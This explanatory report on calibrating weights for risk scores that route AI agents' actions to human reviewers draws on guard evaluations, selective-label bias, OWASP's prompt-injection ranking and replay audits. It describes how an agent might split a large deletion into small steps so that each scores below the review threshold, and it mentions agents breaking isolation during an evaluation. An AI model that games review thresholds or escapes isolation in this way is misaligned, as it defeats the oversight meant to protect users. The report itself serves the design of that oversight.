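The unit of counting matters just as much in tests of automated guards. Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026), in *Shortcut Sensitivity in Agent-Safety Evaluations*, re-examined the results of TS-Guard, a model that judges an agent's steps before they run. One of its test sets, AgentHarm-Traj, has 731 steps from 197 interactions, and TS-Guard's F1 score on the steps was 0.902. F1 combines the share of unsafe cases that a guard catches with the share of its alarms that are correct:

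$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

*TP* is the number of unsafe cases the guard flags, *FP* the number of safe cases it flags, and *FN* the number of unsafe cases it misses. When Demirkiran and Ernstberger gave each interaction equal weight, regardless of how many steps it had, F1 fell to 0.719.

TS-Guard's balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on safe and unsafe cases, rose slightly from 0.754 when steps counted equally to 0.776 when interactions did, so the guard had not got worse at telling the two apart. The published figures imply that it flagged about 97% of unsafe cases under either method, and that it flagged 46% of safe cases when counting by step and 42% when counting by interaction. The mix of cases changed because the 72 harmful interactions averaged 7.29 steps each and the 125 harmless ones averaged 1.65. Safe cases made up 28% of the steps but 63% of the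 interactions, so false alarms affect the result much more when interactions count equally.

The same arithmetic inflates the score of a useless guard. A rule that calls every step unsafe gets an F1 of 0.836 on this test set when steps count equally, but would get about 0.54 with interactions as the unit. An operator who chose weights to maximise F1 over logged steps could easily end up with weights that send nearly everything to review.

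### Actions that never ran

Once the score is in use, it determines which outcomes anyone can observe. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) examines this problem in judges' bail decisions. Researchers can observe whether a defendant commits a crime while awaiting trial only if a judge released that defendant. A study of only those cases therefore covers only people the judges already considered safe.

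The figures in this example are invented, like the rest of the rubric. Suppose agents propose 1,000 irreversible actions in a year. Reviewers check 900 of them, stop 45 they expect to be harmful and approve the other 855, which cause no harm. The remaining 100 run without review, and 1 causes harm. The log therefore contains 1 harmful outcome per 1,000 proposed actions. If the reviewers were right about the 45 they stopped, there would have been 46 harmful outcomes without review.

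An analyst who doesn't want to trust the reviewers can still use the log to set limits on the number of harmful actions. Of the 955 actions with known outcomes, one caused harm. The other 45 actions didn't happen, so the total is between 1, if none of them would have caused harm, and 46, if all of them would have. No statistical method can narrow that range from the log alone, because the log has no outcomes for those 45 actions.

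The weights go wrong when irreversible actions are compared with other actions. Suppose 1,000 reversible actions ran without review and 5 caused harm. In the log, reversible actions would appear five times as dangerous as irreversible ones, so an analyst refitting the weights would lower the weight for irreversibility. Reviewers would then see fewer irreversible actions, and up to 45 harmful outcomes a year that the old weight had prevented could return.

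### What the remaining actions look like

An analyst might try to avoid the reviewers' influence by studying only the actions that ran without review. Under the invented rubric, those are the actions that scored below 50. The rubric has four dimensions with four possible ratings each, which gives 256 combinations. If agents propose one action for each combination, 120 of them run without review.

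| Dimension | Weight | Rated 3 among all actions | Rated 3 among unreviewed actions | Variance kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irreversibility | 40 | 25% | 3% | 56% |
| Reach | 30 | 25% | 10% | 80% |
| Data sensitivity | 20 | 25% | 15% | 91% |
| Departure from authorisation | 10 | 25% | 20% | 98% |

The more weight a dimension has, the less the analyst sees of outcomes for actions rated high on it. Only 4 of the 64 fully irreversible combinations run without review, and all 4 have a rating of 0 on reach, so the sample contains no fully irreversible actions that affect many people, which is the case where the weight matters most. In a simple regression, the precision of an estimated slope depends on the variance of the ratings, so the analyst would need about 1.8 times as many cases from this restricted sample to estimate the effect of irreversibility as precisely as from the full range.

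The dimensions also become correlated among the actions that run. Irreversibility and reach are unrelated across all 256 combinations, but among the 120 that run their correlation is about −0.38, because an action rated high on both would have scored too high to run. This is known as Berkson's paradox. Fully reversible actions in the sample have an average reach of 1.33, while fully irreversible ones have a reach of 0. If wide reach causes harm, any comparison that leaves out reach will make irreversible actions look safer than they are.

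A regression that includes all four ratings can correct for this if the formula has the right shape and the ratings alone decided which actions ran. Its estimates will still be imprecise, but not systematically wrong. This no longer holds when the analyst adds actions that reviewers approved, because reviewers use information that the ratings don't include. For example, a reviewer might open a folder the agent wants to delete, see that it holds duplicates and approve the deletion. Approved irreversible actions therefore consist largely of cases with some reassuring feature that the log doesn't record, and the regression wrongly attributes their good outcomes to irreversibility.

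Lakkaraju and colleagues offer a partial solution, which they call contraction. It relies on decision-makers who differ in strictness and receive their cases roughly at random. Suppose two reviewers each get 100 comparable actions. The lenient one approves 90, of which 6 cause harm, and the strict one approves 80, of which 5 cause harm. To test new weights, an analyst rescores the lenient reviewer's 90 approved actions and removes the 10 with the riskiest scores. If 4 of those 10 were harmful, the remaining 80 include 2 harmful actions, compared with the strict reviewer's 5. The new weights did better with the same number of approvals, and the calculation used only observed outcomes.

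A sample this small would prove nothing, but the method also works with larger samples. However, contraction provides no evidence about actions that even the most lenient reviewer stops, which might include deleting a production database. It also fails if a team sends its most worrying cases to its strictest reviewer, which is a natural thing to do.

### OWASP's incident record

Selective evidence has already affected a widely used ranking of AI risks, the *Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026*, published in August (OWASP, 2026). The list ranks risks in software built on large language models. Earlier editions relied entirely on practitioners' votes, but for this one the project's leaders also collected records of 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms. ReversingLabs reports that they built classifiers to read the records and found that 6,639 (86%) had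 enough detail to categorize. Steve Wilson, the project's founder, told ReversingLabs that this was the first time in three years that the project had enough data to affect the ranking.

Votes still had about 75% of the weight and incidents about 25%. Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026) quotes the leaders' reason, that "one noisy year of data" should not overturn practitioners' judgement. They considered 25% enough to move a category by a tier where opinion and evidence differed widely.

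| Category | 2025 rank | 2026 rank |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1 | 1 |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | 2 |
| Excessive agency | 6 | 3 |
| Supply chain | 3 | 4 |
| Data and model poisoning | 4 | 5 |
| Unbounded consumption | 10 | 6 |
| Misinformation | 9 | 7 |
| Hidden context exposure (formerly system prompt leakage) | 7 | 8 |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses | 8 | 9 |
| Improper output handling | 5 | 10 |

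Prompt injection is input that makes a model behave in ways its developers did not intend, such as an instruction hidden in a web page that an assistant reads. Practitioners voted it the top LLM risk, but it would not have made the top ten on the incident record alone, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. OWASP's leaders attribute the gap to a "defense effect", in which teams work so hard to block prompt injection that few successful attacks reach a public database. The 45 stopped actions are an example of the same problem on a smaller scale.

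Misinformation had the opposite pattern, ranking near the bottom in the votes but near the top in the incident record, and it moved up two places. Excessive agency, which covers systems with more permissions or autonomy than they need, rose because both the votes and the incidents supported a higher rank. Unbounded consumption, meaning runaway use of computing resources, rose because of the votes.

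The 75% share for votes doesn't fully explain why prompt injection stayed first. If OWASP had simply averaged the two rankings, prompt injection's average would have been at best 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11, or 3.5. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) points out that votes and incidents agree fully on sensitive information disclosure. If it was second in both, its average would be 2 and it would have taken first place. OWASP must have combined more detailed data than ranks, such as the size of each category's vote, or used judgement to adjust for the defense effect.

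The explanation is plausible, but a low incident count can't confirm it. Strong defences produce few recorded attacks, and so does a risk that practitioners overrate. The count could also be low because victims rarely trace incidents back to the category, or because vulnerability databases are a poor place to look for them. Telling these apart requires knowing how many attacks defenders stopped and how many of those would have succeeded. OWASP can't get those numbers from public databases. An operator has a better chance with its own agents, since its log contains the actions its reviewers blocked.

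An operator can't copy weights from this list, because it ranks categories of risk, whereas a safety score ranks actions, and one action can involve several categories. OWASP's leaders also limit the list to models that serve as components of an application. They refer readers to a separate list for agents once a model has tools, memory between sessions and downstream consequences. The method is the useful precedent, especially comparing expert opinion with a record of incidents and publishing where the two disagree. In OWASP's announcement of the list, Wilson describes it as testing the community's expertise against real incidents, although the defense effect made the test weakest for the top-ranked risk.

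### Behaviour that adapts to the score

Stopped actions have no outcome, but the score can also change the outcomes of actions that run. Lenert, Matheny and Walsh (2019) describe how this happens in medicine in *Prognostic Models Will Be Victims of Their Own Success, Unless…*. A hospital introduces a model that warns of patients at high risk. Clinicians act on the warnings, some of the patients recover, and the model appears to have overestimated their risk. If the hospital refits the model to the new records, the refitted model predicts that such patients will do well and stops warning about them. Lenert and colleagues argue that people who maintain such models have to account for the treatment that the predictions prompt.

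Computer scientists call a prediction performative if it changes what it predicts. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, write the data as a distribution *D*(*w*) that depends on the weights *w* in use. Weights are stable if they are the best fit to the data that they themselves produce:

$$w^{*} = \arg\min_{w}\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(w^{*})}\bigl[\ell(z; w)\bigr]$$

Here *z* is a logged case and ℓ is the loss from predicting it with weights *w*. Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated refitting settles at such a point if the loss function is well behaved and the data shift only a little when the weights change. Irreversible actions in the example violate the second condition. When their weight is high, the log shows 1 harmful outcome per 1,000, so the analyst lowers it. The actions then go ahead without review, the log shows 46 per 1,000, and the analyst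 raises the weight again. The weights could swing back and forth for years, and each revision would look well supported by the latest data. Even where refitting settles, the stable weights may not be the ones that lead to the least harm, because they only have to fit the data collected under them.

Recording whether a person reviewed each action and including that in the regression doesn't solve the problem in a strict system, because people review every action that scores 50 or more and none that scores below 50. There are no unreviewed actions with high scores to compare with the reviewed ones. The best available comparison is between actions just below the threshold and those at or just above it, which score 46.7 and 50 in the invented rubric. This comparison gives a rough estimate of how much harm review prevents among borderline actions, but it can't be used to estimate the effect of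 review on an action that scores 90.

Agents and their users can also adapt to the scoring. Under the invented rubric, an agent that permanently empties the folders of 50 users in one command gets 40 points for irreversibility and 30 for reach, and has to wait for a reviewer. If it empties the folders one at a time and the rater gives each deletion a 0 on reach, each scores 40 and runs immediately. This can happen without anyone intending it. A developer who finds that large batches get delayed may switch to small ones, and an agent whose training rewards finished tasks may learn to do the same. The log then records the harm under low reach, so reach seems to predict harm less well than it used to. Grouping linked actions into one incident, as with the 700 agents, makes part of the pattern visible again.

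### Ways to recover unseen outcomes

Three methods can fill in some of what is missing. They are replay, blind audits and the random release of low-stakes actions.

In a replay, the operator restores a copy of the system as it stood before a stopped action, lets the action run and watches what breaks. For the 45 stopped actions, this would replace the reviewers' opinions with results, and it is the only one of the three methods that can safely produce outcomes for the most dangerous actions. It works well for deletions and configuration changes, whose effects appear in the copied system. It works less well for an email to a customer, because the copy can't show how the customer would respond. Agents built on language models can also take a different next step each time, so an operator may need to replay a case several times to learn how often it ends badly. The copy also has to be properly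 isolated. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were in an evaluation at the time and were supposed to be isolated from one another.

For a blind audit, the operator draws a random sample of actions, some stopped and some not, and gives it to assessors who don't know the score, the first reviewer's decision or the outcome. Suppose the sample contains 15 of the 45 stopped actions and the assessors consider 12 of them harmful. That suggests about 36 of the 45 were harmful, which lowers the estimate of harm without review from 46 to 37. An audit is cheap, exposes nobody to risk, and can cover messages and payments that a replay can't imitate. But it provides a second opinion rather than an observed outcome, so if all the assessors share a mistaken belief, for instance that deletions are always worse than leaks, the results will appear to support it.

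Random release produces real outcomes for actions that the operator would normally stop. The operator lets a small, randomly chosen share of them go ahead and logs each action's probability of release. If it releases 1 in 20, each released action stands for 20. Suppose the operator would normally stop 400 low-stakes actions in a year, and it releases 20 of them. If 1 of the 20 causes harm, the estimate is 20 harmful actions among the 400. That estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from less than 1 to about 100.

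The method is acceptable only where the worst plausible result is minor and falls on people who have agreed to it. Releasing a random share of attempts to delete production databases would be reckless, even though it would yield excellent data. Operators can sometimes reduce the possible harm first. For example, an administrator can quietly copy the shared folder before action X and then let the deletion run. If somebody asks for the files a month later, the team can restore them and log a case of contained harm.

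Because the release programme is limited to low-stakes actions, it tests only mild versions of each dimension, but the weights also have to work for severe ones. The harm rate for deleted scratch folders is a poor guide to the harm rate for deleted medical records. Replaying stopped actions in a copy of the system can cover part of this gap, so an operator with a limited budget should probably replay those with the highest ratings and use random release near the bottom of the range. If it also replays some of the released actions, it can check whether the copy gives the same results as the real system before relying on replay for actions that are too dangerous to release.

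## How a dimension comes to count for too little or too much

With outcomes from a replay, an operator can check whether each weight sends the right actions to reviewers.

A dimension is under-weighted if raising its weight would lower expected loss at the same number of reviews. It is over-weighted if lowering its weight would do so. If reviewers can look at *n* actions and stop every harmful one they see, the expected loss is

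$$L(w) = \sum_{i\,\notin\,\text{top}_n(w)} p_i\,s_i$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that action *i* causes harm, $s_i$ is the severity of that harm, and $\text{top}_n(w)$ is the set of *n* actions that score highest under the weights *w*.

The number of reviews has to stay fixed, because otherwise almost every dimension would look under-weighted. Raising any weight while the threshold stays at 50 sends more actions to reviewers, and more reviews usually prevent more harm. With the number fixed, each action that enters the queue pushes another one out. If a higher weight brings in 200 actions that would have caused 6 harms and pushes out 200 that then cause 1 (invented figures, with equal severity), the change prevents a net 5 harms. *STARS* (2026) also assumes a limited review budget, and ranks an agent's calls to installed skills by risk so that the most dangerous ones are reviewed.

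A high data sensitivity rating on one harmful action is not enough reason to give data sensitivity more weight, though people often make this argument after an incident. High ratings may be just as common among harmless actions. A reviewer may also have seen the harmful action and approved it, in which case a higher weight would have changed nothing. People who argue this way also overlook the actions that would lose their reviews to make room for the added ones.

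### A replay of 10,000 actions

In an invented example, an operator replays 10,000 logged actions, and 60 of them cause harm. The replay includes blocked actions because leaving them out would distort the counts. A rating of 2 or 3 counts as high.

| Dimension | Rating | Actions | Harmful | Harm rate | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Departure from authorisation | High | 1,000 | 30 | 3.0% | 9.2 (5.6 to 15.4) |
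| | Low | 9,000 | 30 | 0.33% | |
| Data sensitivity | High | 2,000 | 14 | 0.70% | 1.2 (0.67 to 2.2) |
| | Low | 8,000 | 46 | 0.58% | |

The odds of harm are the number of harmful actions divided by the number of harmless ones, and the odds ratio compares the odds in the two groups. For departure from authorisation,

$$\text{OR} = \frac{30/970}{30/8970} = 9.2 \qquad \text{interval} = \exp\!\left(\ln \text{OR} \pm 1.96\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{30}+\tfrac{1}{970}+\tfrac{1}{30}+\tfrac{1}{8970}}\right)$$

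Even the low end of the interval is well above 1, yet this dimension has the smallest weight in the rubric, at 10, so it looks under-weighted. The table isn't enough to confirm this, because it doesn't show how severe the harms were or how many of the 30 harmful actions already reach reviewers because of their ratings on other dimensions.

Data sensitivity has a weight of 20 and may be over-weighted, but the data do not show it. The confidence interval for its odds ratio runs from 0.67 to 2.2, so a high rating could go with lower odds of harm than a low rating, or with more than twice the odds. About three-quarters of the variance in the estimate comes from the 14 harmful actions in the high group, so thousands more harmless actions would hardly narrow the interval. The weight may also reflect how bad a leak is, which counting harms cannot test.

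The same figures show why a single incident is poor evidence. Of the 60 harmful actions, 23% had a high rating on data sensitivity, but so did 20% of all actions. Even if the rating were almost unrelated to harm, nearly one incident in four would seem to support giving data sensitivity a higher weight.

A mismatch between a weight and an odds ratio may come from how assessors rate actions, which tasks the agent does, or the formula itself, rather than from a wrong weight. In those cases, changing the weight would hide the problem and probably create errors elsewhere.

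### Two dimensions that rate the same thing

A rating guide might include a rule that raises irreversibility when many people would notice the loss, even though reach already measures how many people an action affects. Suppose the listed weights are 30 for reach and 40 for irreversibility. If each step of reach adds half a step of irreversibility on average, the effective weight of reach is 30 + 0.5 × 40, or 50.

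Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Criteria Matter*, describe how overlapping criteria can give one quality too much weight in rubrics that grade answers written by language models. In their example, one answer explains both the benefits and the drawbacks of longer hours, but a less informative answer scores higher because its recommendation satisfies three overlapping criteria. They also tested reducing the weights of correlated criteria. This picked the preferred answer more often than equal weights did on all six benchmarks, but only by 0.9 to 2.7 percentage points. Their own method, in which a language model compares the importance of criteria two at a time, gained 1.3 to 4.2 points.

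*Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) recommends pruning redundant criteria and adjusting the weights of correlated ones. *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026) more cautiously removes only exact duplicates, because similar criteria from independent roles may be a sign that something is important. That can be a good reason to give a dimension more weight, but the operator should do so by raising its listed weight, where colleagues can see the change and object.

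Changing one property of an action at a time is a better test for double counting than checking whether two ratings correlate. Ratings can correlate without double counting, because some actions really are both irreversible and wide in reach. *AURA-Eval* (2026), a framework for evaluating how agents act under risk, defines its dimensions in a way that allows this test. Under its definitions, leaking the same credentials to a thousand people instead of one changes the scale of the harm but not its intensity.

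An operator can give assessors pairs of descriptions that differ only in the number of people affected. If the irreversibility ratings change too, assessors are counting reach twice, and the rating guide needs fixing. Lowering the weight of reach to offset the double counting would make actions that assessors had rated correctly score too low. If the irreversibility ratings stay the same and reach's contribution to the score still doesn't match the harm observed, the weight is more likely to be wrong.

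### A scale whose top values nobody uses

A strict rating guide could reserve ratings of 2 and 3 on departure from authorisation for agents that conceal what they did. Nearly every breach would then get a 1 and add 3.3 points, so the dimension would usually count as if its weight were 3.3 instead of 10.

A dimension can count for too much when its scale has no upper limit. *Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) scores the AI agents of a simulated bank. A simple version of its formula multiplies impact by autonomy and adds points for every tool an agent can use. A log indexer with little impact or autonomy gets 2 points from the product and 30 from its 60 read-only tools. Its total of 32 is higher than the 29 for an agent that appraises collateral.

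Narayanan and Nagaraj therefore cap the tool points at 20 and give them 40% of the weight, which lowers the indexer to 9.2 and puts it in the lowest of three risk tiers. The collateral agent, at 15.8, is in the middle tier. However, four tools that can make irreversible changes, such as executing trades, reach 20 points, and so do forty read-only tools on internal data. Both toolsets then get the same tool score, and adding more tools to either doesn't raise it. The simulation contains no record of losses, so it doesn't test whether 20 is a good limit.

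Counting how often assessors use each rating will show whether the top of the scale is unused, but not why. To find out, the operator can mix a few invented severe cases into the assessors' work. If assessors rate those cases 3, the top is unused only because nothing that severe has happened yet, and the weight can stay. If they rate them 1, the rating guide is too strict. Tripling the weight would correct the score of an ordinary breach, but once somebody fixed the guide, the worst breach would add 30 points instead of 10.

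### Noisy ratings

Random errors in the ratings weaken the apparent link between a dimension and harm. In the invented replay, suppose assessors give a low rating on departure from authorisation to 20% of the actions that should be rated high, and a high rating to 10% of those that should be rated low. The high group would then contain 27 harmful actions out of 1,700, and the low group 33 out of 8,300. The odds ratio falls from 9.2 to 4.0, although the agents behaved as before.

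The best weight for a noisy rating is lower than for an accurate one. If an operator lowers a dimension's weight because its ratings are noisy, then improves the ratings without raising the weight again, the dimension will count for too little.

Language models that apply rubrics are fairly noisy. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reran identical requests and found that the three models tested changed 13.8%, 7.4% and 12.1% of their verdicts. *Autorubric* (2026) compared two models on 2,793 judgements using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.48 on the least important criteria and between 0.53 and 0.57 on the others. Both studies graded the quality of written answers, so the error rates for actions could be quite different.

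Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty*, propose giving each judgement a weight based on how certain it is. A language model decides whether an answer meets a criterion, and they put the question to it in six wordings with the same meaning. The majority gives the verdict. The gap between the average of the six answers (1 for yes, 0 for no) and the verdict measures the model's uncertainty. To calibrate this gap, they use *N* judgements whose correct answers are known, measuring there the distance between the average and the correct answer:

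$$\text{raw weight} = \frac{1 + \text{number of calibration cases with a gap at least as large}}{N + 1}$$

The raw weight is a conformal *p*-value. If all six wordings produce the same answer, the gap is 0 and the raw weight is 1. If five agree and one differs, the gap is 1/6. If 499 of 1,999 calibration cases had a gap at least that large (invented figures), the raw weight would be (499 + 1)/(1,999 + 1), or 0.25. The raw weights are then divided by their sum so that they add up to 1. If new cases resemble the calibration cases, the probability that a judgement is both correct and weighted at or below any level α is at most α. The method does not protect against errors that all six wordings share, which get full weight.

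Pan and colleagues calibrated the method on about 2,000 labelled judgements from 200 prompts. They tested it with three language models on five benchmarks of answer pairs, with one answer in each pair marked as preferred. It beat equal weights in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark, by a relative 1.8% to 21.5%. In the best case, accuracy rose from 0.625 to 0.759. Majority voting alone reached 0.682 in that case, and a simpler version of the weights without voting reached 0.716, so voting and weighting both helped.

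In one comparison, the choice of criteria mattered much more than the weights. When criteria written by a language model replaced the human-audited ones for one benchmark, accuracy with equal weights fell from 0.780 to 0.501, about chance. The new weights raised it only to 0.515.

Copying this method into a safety score would be risky, because doubt about whether an action is reversible is normally a reason to have someone review it. Suppose action X would permanently delete a shared folder, and the six wordings produce a five-to-one split on whether anyone can undo it. Multiplying the irreversibility weight by 0.25 and rescaling the weights to total 100 would lower X's score from 50 to 28.6, and the deletion would run without review.

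The six wordings are more useful as a diagnostic. An operator can have a sample of actions rated several times, without showing assessors the outcomes, and recalculate the odds ratio from the average ratings. If it rises substantially, noise was weakening the measured link with harm. If it barely changes and still doesn't match the weight, noise is unlikely to explain the mismatch, although repeated ratings won't reveal a mistake that every assessor makes.

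### A change in the mix of tasks

The weak result for data sensitivity could come from a change in the agent's work. Suppose the agent wrote code in the first half of the replayed period and answered customers in the second. Four-fifths of the actions rated high on data sensitivity come from customer service, where little goes wrong. These invented counts add up to those in the replay:

| Task | High data sensitivity: harmful | Low data sensitivity: harmful | Odds ratio |
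|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 8 of 400 (2.0%) | 40 of 4,000 (1.0%) | 2.0 |
| Customer service | 6 of 1,600 (0.38%) | 6 of 4,000 (0.15%) | 2.5 |
| Both together | 14 of 2,000 (0.70%) | 46 of 8,000 (0.58%) | 1.2 |

Sensitive data at least doubles the odds of harm in each kind of work, but most of this effect disappears when the two kinds are combined in one table. The precision-weighted average of the two odds ratios is 2.2 (95% interval 1.1 to 4.1). An operator who lowered the weight because of the combined figure would be responding to the new workload rather than to a change in the effect of sensitive data.

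Making a separate table for each task shows whether the weight or the mix of tasks is responsible. A weight that is wrong in general will also fail to match the outcomes within tasks. If the odds ratios within tasks are steady and only the combined ratio changes, the change comes from the mix of tasks.

Sometimes a dimension's link with harm differs between tasks. Xu and colleagues, whose insurance score the second section described, found that in coding tasks, riskier-looking actions went with more failures. In a quick test on customer-service tasks, the relationship could reverse, because an agent that did very little might have failed when company policy prevented it from acting. A failed task isn't necessarily a harmful one, but if harm followed the same pattern, no single set of weights would suit both kinds of task.

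### Combinations that a sum cannot express

Splitting the departure-from-authorisation result by irreversibility shows another possible cause. The counts are again invented and add up to those in the replay.

| | High departure: harmful | Low departure: harmful | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| High irreversibility | 24 of 200 (12%) | 8 of 1,800 (0.44%) | 30.5 |
| Low irreversibility | 6 of 800 (0.75%) | 22 of 7,200 (0.31%) | 2.5 |

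Actions that are both irreversible and unauthorised make up 2% of all actions and cause 40% of the harm. If an unauthorised action is reversible, the owner usually has time to notice and undo it. Irreversible actions that a user asked for are mostly ones the user wanted.

A weighted sum can't represent this pattern because a high departure rating adds the same number of points whatever the irreversibility rating is. Even if the points stand for log odds, so that the effects multiply, the other three groups imply a harm rate of about 1.1% for the combination. That is about 2 harmful actions out of 200, but the table shows 24.

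Raising the weight of departure from authorisation would move the 800 reversible breaches up the queue as well. A rule that sends every action rated high on both dimensions to review would catch the 24 harmful actions in 200 reviews. The operator could also add a term to the score that multiplies the two ratings.

SARS, the score for agent skills, has the same limitation. Hossain and colleagues gave irreversibility a lower weight on the grounds that it only makes attacks worse. That describes a multiplier, but their formula adds it. The worst irreversibility rating adds 1.67 points to a skill's score whether an attacker can hijack the skill easily or not at all.

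*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues that a risk score must not replace fixed checks for constraints that an organisation will not compromise on, such as a ban on sending personal data to outside domains without explicit approval. It says the organisation should use the score only to decide whether an otherwise allowed action needs extra approval or logging. This is a good argument for a veto where the organisation has already decided what it forbids. For the combination in the table, however, the case for a rule depends on the harm rate, which later data could change.

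The operator can tell an interaction from a wrong weight by comparing the odds ratios in the two rows. If they are similar but don't fit the weight, changing the weight may be enough. Ratios as far apart as 30.5 and 2.5 suggest an interaction. The operator should choose in advance which pairs to test, because four dimensions form six pairs and one of them may look striking by chance. Fitting all the dimensions together gives a more reliable test.

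### What each error costs

Giving a dimension too little weight leads to missed harm. If the 200 irreversible and unauthorised actions score just below the cutoff for review, 24 harmful actions that a reviewer could have stopped go ahead.

Over-weighting a dimension spends money on reviews that catch few harms. Xu and colleagues assume that an engineer's review of a coding action costs $80. At that price, reviewing the 200 combined cases would cost $16,000, or about $670 for each harmful action caught. Reviewing the 800 reversible breaches would cost $64,000 and catch 6 harmful actions, or about $10,700 for each. Reviewing the reversible breaches might still be worthwhile if each harm cost more than $10,700, but not if a typical one took an hour to repair.

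A control can intervene more often and still leave larger losses. Xu and colleagues compared two controls on 1,000 logs of coding agents. The first intervened whenever an agent used a dangerous type of tool, such as one for deletions, databases or payments. It intervened on 25.7% of the logs, and the average loss in the worst 5% of cases was $5,018. The second intervened only when the expected saving exceeded the cost of intervening. It intervened on 18.8% of the logs, and the corresponding average was $3,069. The size of this advantage is doubtful, because Xu and colleagues calculated the losses from their own scenarios, and the second control used the same kind of estimate to choose its cases. But the result illustrates how relying on a crude danger sign can use up reviews that would do more good elsewhere.

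When the number of reviews is fixed, over-weighting one dimension takes attention away from the others. Suppose, using invented figures, that 1,000 reviews include 40 harmful actions and reviewers recognise 90% of them, or 36. If an over-weighted dimension replaces 10 of those harmful actions with harmless ones, reviewers catch 27 of the remaining 30. If they also get used to approving everything and recognise only 80%, they catch 24. Xu and colleagues mention alert fatigue as a reason not to raise alarms about read-only actions, but they don't measure it. An operator could measure it by adding known harmful test cases to the queue and recording how many the reviewers stop.

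Operators who respond only to incidents will tend to raise weights and seldom lower them, because missed harm eventually leads to complaints but nobody files an incident report about an unnecessary review. To find over-weighted dimensions, they can check which dimensions' points were needed for each reviewed action to reach the threshold. If a dimension often brings actions into review and replays rarely reveal harm in them, it is a candidate for a lower weight, once the operator has ruled out faults in the ratings, the tasks and the formula.

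## How much a change of weights alters decisions

Correcting a wrong weight may change very few decisions. Psychologists found in the 1970s that scores with crude weights often predict about as well as scores with carefully estimated ones. A US transport agency has used a similar finding to justify simplifying its safety score. An operator should therefore find out how many decisions new weights would change before putting much work into them.

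### The case for equal weights

Robyn Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, compared human judges with weighted sums that used random weights, equal weights or weights from a regression. He standardised the variables, so that a typical difference between two cases counted the same on each, and set their signs so that a higher value always predicted a higher outcome. This table gives the correlation between predictions and outcomes. The regression figures are for cases not used to fit the regression.

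| Prediction | Judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Regression weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis in 861 patients | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Grades of 90 graduate students | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later faculty ratings of 111 graduate students | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Equal weights beat the judges every time and beat the regression in both groups of students. Regression finds the best weights for the cases it is fitted to, but with only about a hundred students, those weights partly reflect chance patterns in the sample. With 861 patients, regression clearly beat equal weights. Estimated weights can therefore improve on equal ones, but can also do worse if they are estimated badly.

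In *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models*, Howard Wainer (1976) argued mathematically that replacing the best weights with equal weights reduces accuracy only slightly on average, if the dimensions are all scored in the same direction and none of the best weights is extreme. The loss is smaller still when the dimensions are positively correlated.

The correlation between two scores that use different weights shows why. If the dimensions are standardised and every pair has the same correlation ρ, scores with weights *w* and *v* have a correlation of

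$$r = \frac{(1-\rho)\sum w_d v_d + \rho \sum w_d \sum v_d}{\sqrt{\bigl[(1-\rho)\sum w_d^2 + \rho(\sum w_d)^2\bigr]\bigl[(1-\rho)\sum v_d^2 + \rho(\sum v_d)^2\bigr]}}$$

The invented rubric has weights of 40, 30, 20 and 10. If an operator changed them all to 25, the correlation between the old and new scores would be 0.91 if the dimensions were uncorrelated, and 0.98 if each pair of dimensions had a correlation of 0.5. When actions that rate high on one dimension usually rate high on the others, moving weight between dimensions changes their scores little.

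### When safety ratings break the conditions

Ratings on different safety dimensions may not be positively correlated. For example, irreversibility and reach are negatively correlated among the actions that run without review under the invented rubric. If every pair of dimensions had a correlation of −0.2, the correlation between the original score and the equal-weights score would fall to 0.79.

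The dimensions may also differ in whether higher scores go with more failures or fewer. Xu and colleagues' quick test suggested that in customer service, riskier-looking actions might go with fewer failures. An operator who gives a dimension a positive weight when it should have a negative one loses accuracy, and equal weights don't fix this.

Standardising the ratings also changes the effect of equal weights. In the invented replay of 10,000 actions, 10% had a high rating on departure from authorisation and 20% had one on data sensitivity. If each dimension is rated only high or low, the standard deviations are 0.3 and 0.4. Standardising divides by these numbers, so going from low to high on departure would add a third more points than doing so on data sensitivity, despite the equal weights.

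A more serious problem is that a correlation counts all actions equally, while harm can be concentrated in a few. In the same replay, actions that were both irreversible and unauthorised made up 2% of the total and caused 40% of the harm. A revised score could rank the other 98% sensibly and still place these just below the threshold. It would correlate well with the old score, but the operator would miss the most harmful actions.

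### The US truck-carrier score

The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA) has tested simpler weights on a much larger scale. Its Safety Measurement System sorts the violations that inspectors find into categories, such as unsafe driving and vehicle maintenance, and gives each one a weight from 1 to 10. In each category, the system adds up a carrier's weighted violations, counting recent ones more, and adjusts for the carrier's size or number of inspections. It then ranks the carrier against similar carriers. A carrier whose percentile reaches the category's threshold may get a warning letter or an investigation.

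The weights came mostly from data. As FMCSA's *Carrier Safety Measurement System (CSMS) Violation Severity Weights* (2009) describes, analysts put similar violations into groups and used five years of drivers' records to estimate how crashes varied with the rate of violations in each group. The regression gave a ratio for each group, which is the factor by which expected crashes multiply when the driver has one more such violation per inspection. Within each category, the group with the lowest ratio got a weight of 1, the one with the highest got 10, and the rest fell in between in proportion:

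$$\text{weight} = 1 + 9 \times \frac{\text{ratio} - \text{lowest ratio}}{\text{highest ratio} - \text{lowest ratio}}$$

The analysts then raised the weights of violations that make crashes worse, tested the new weights against crashes in the following 18 months, and asked experts to correct for what the data had missed. The final weights therefore combine likelihood, severity and expert opinion.

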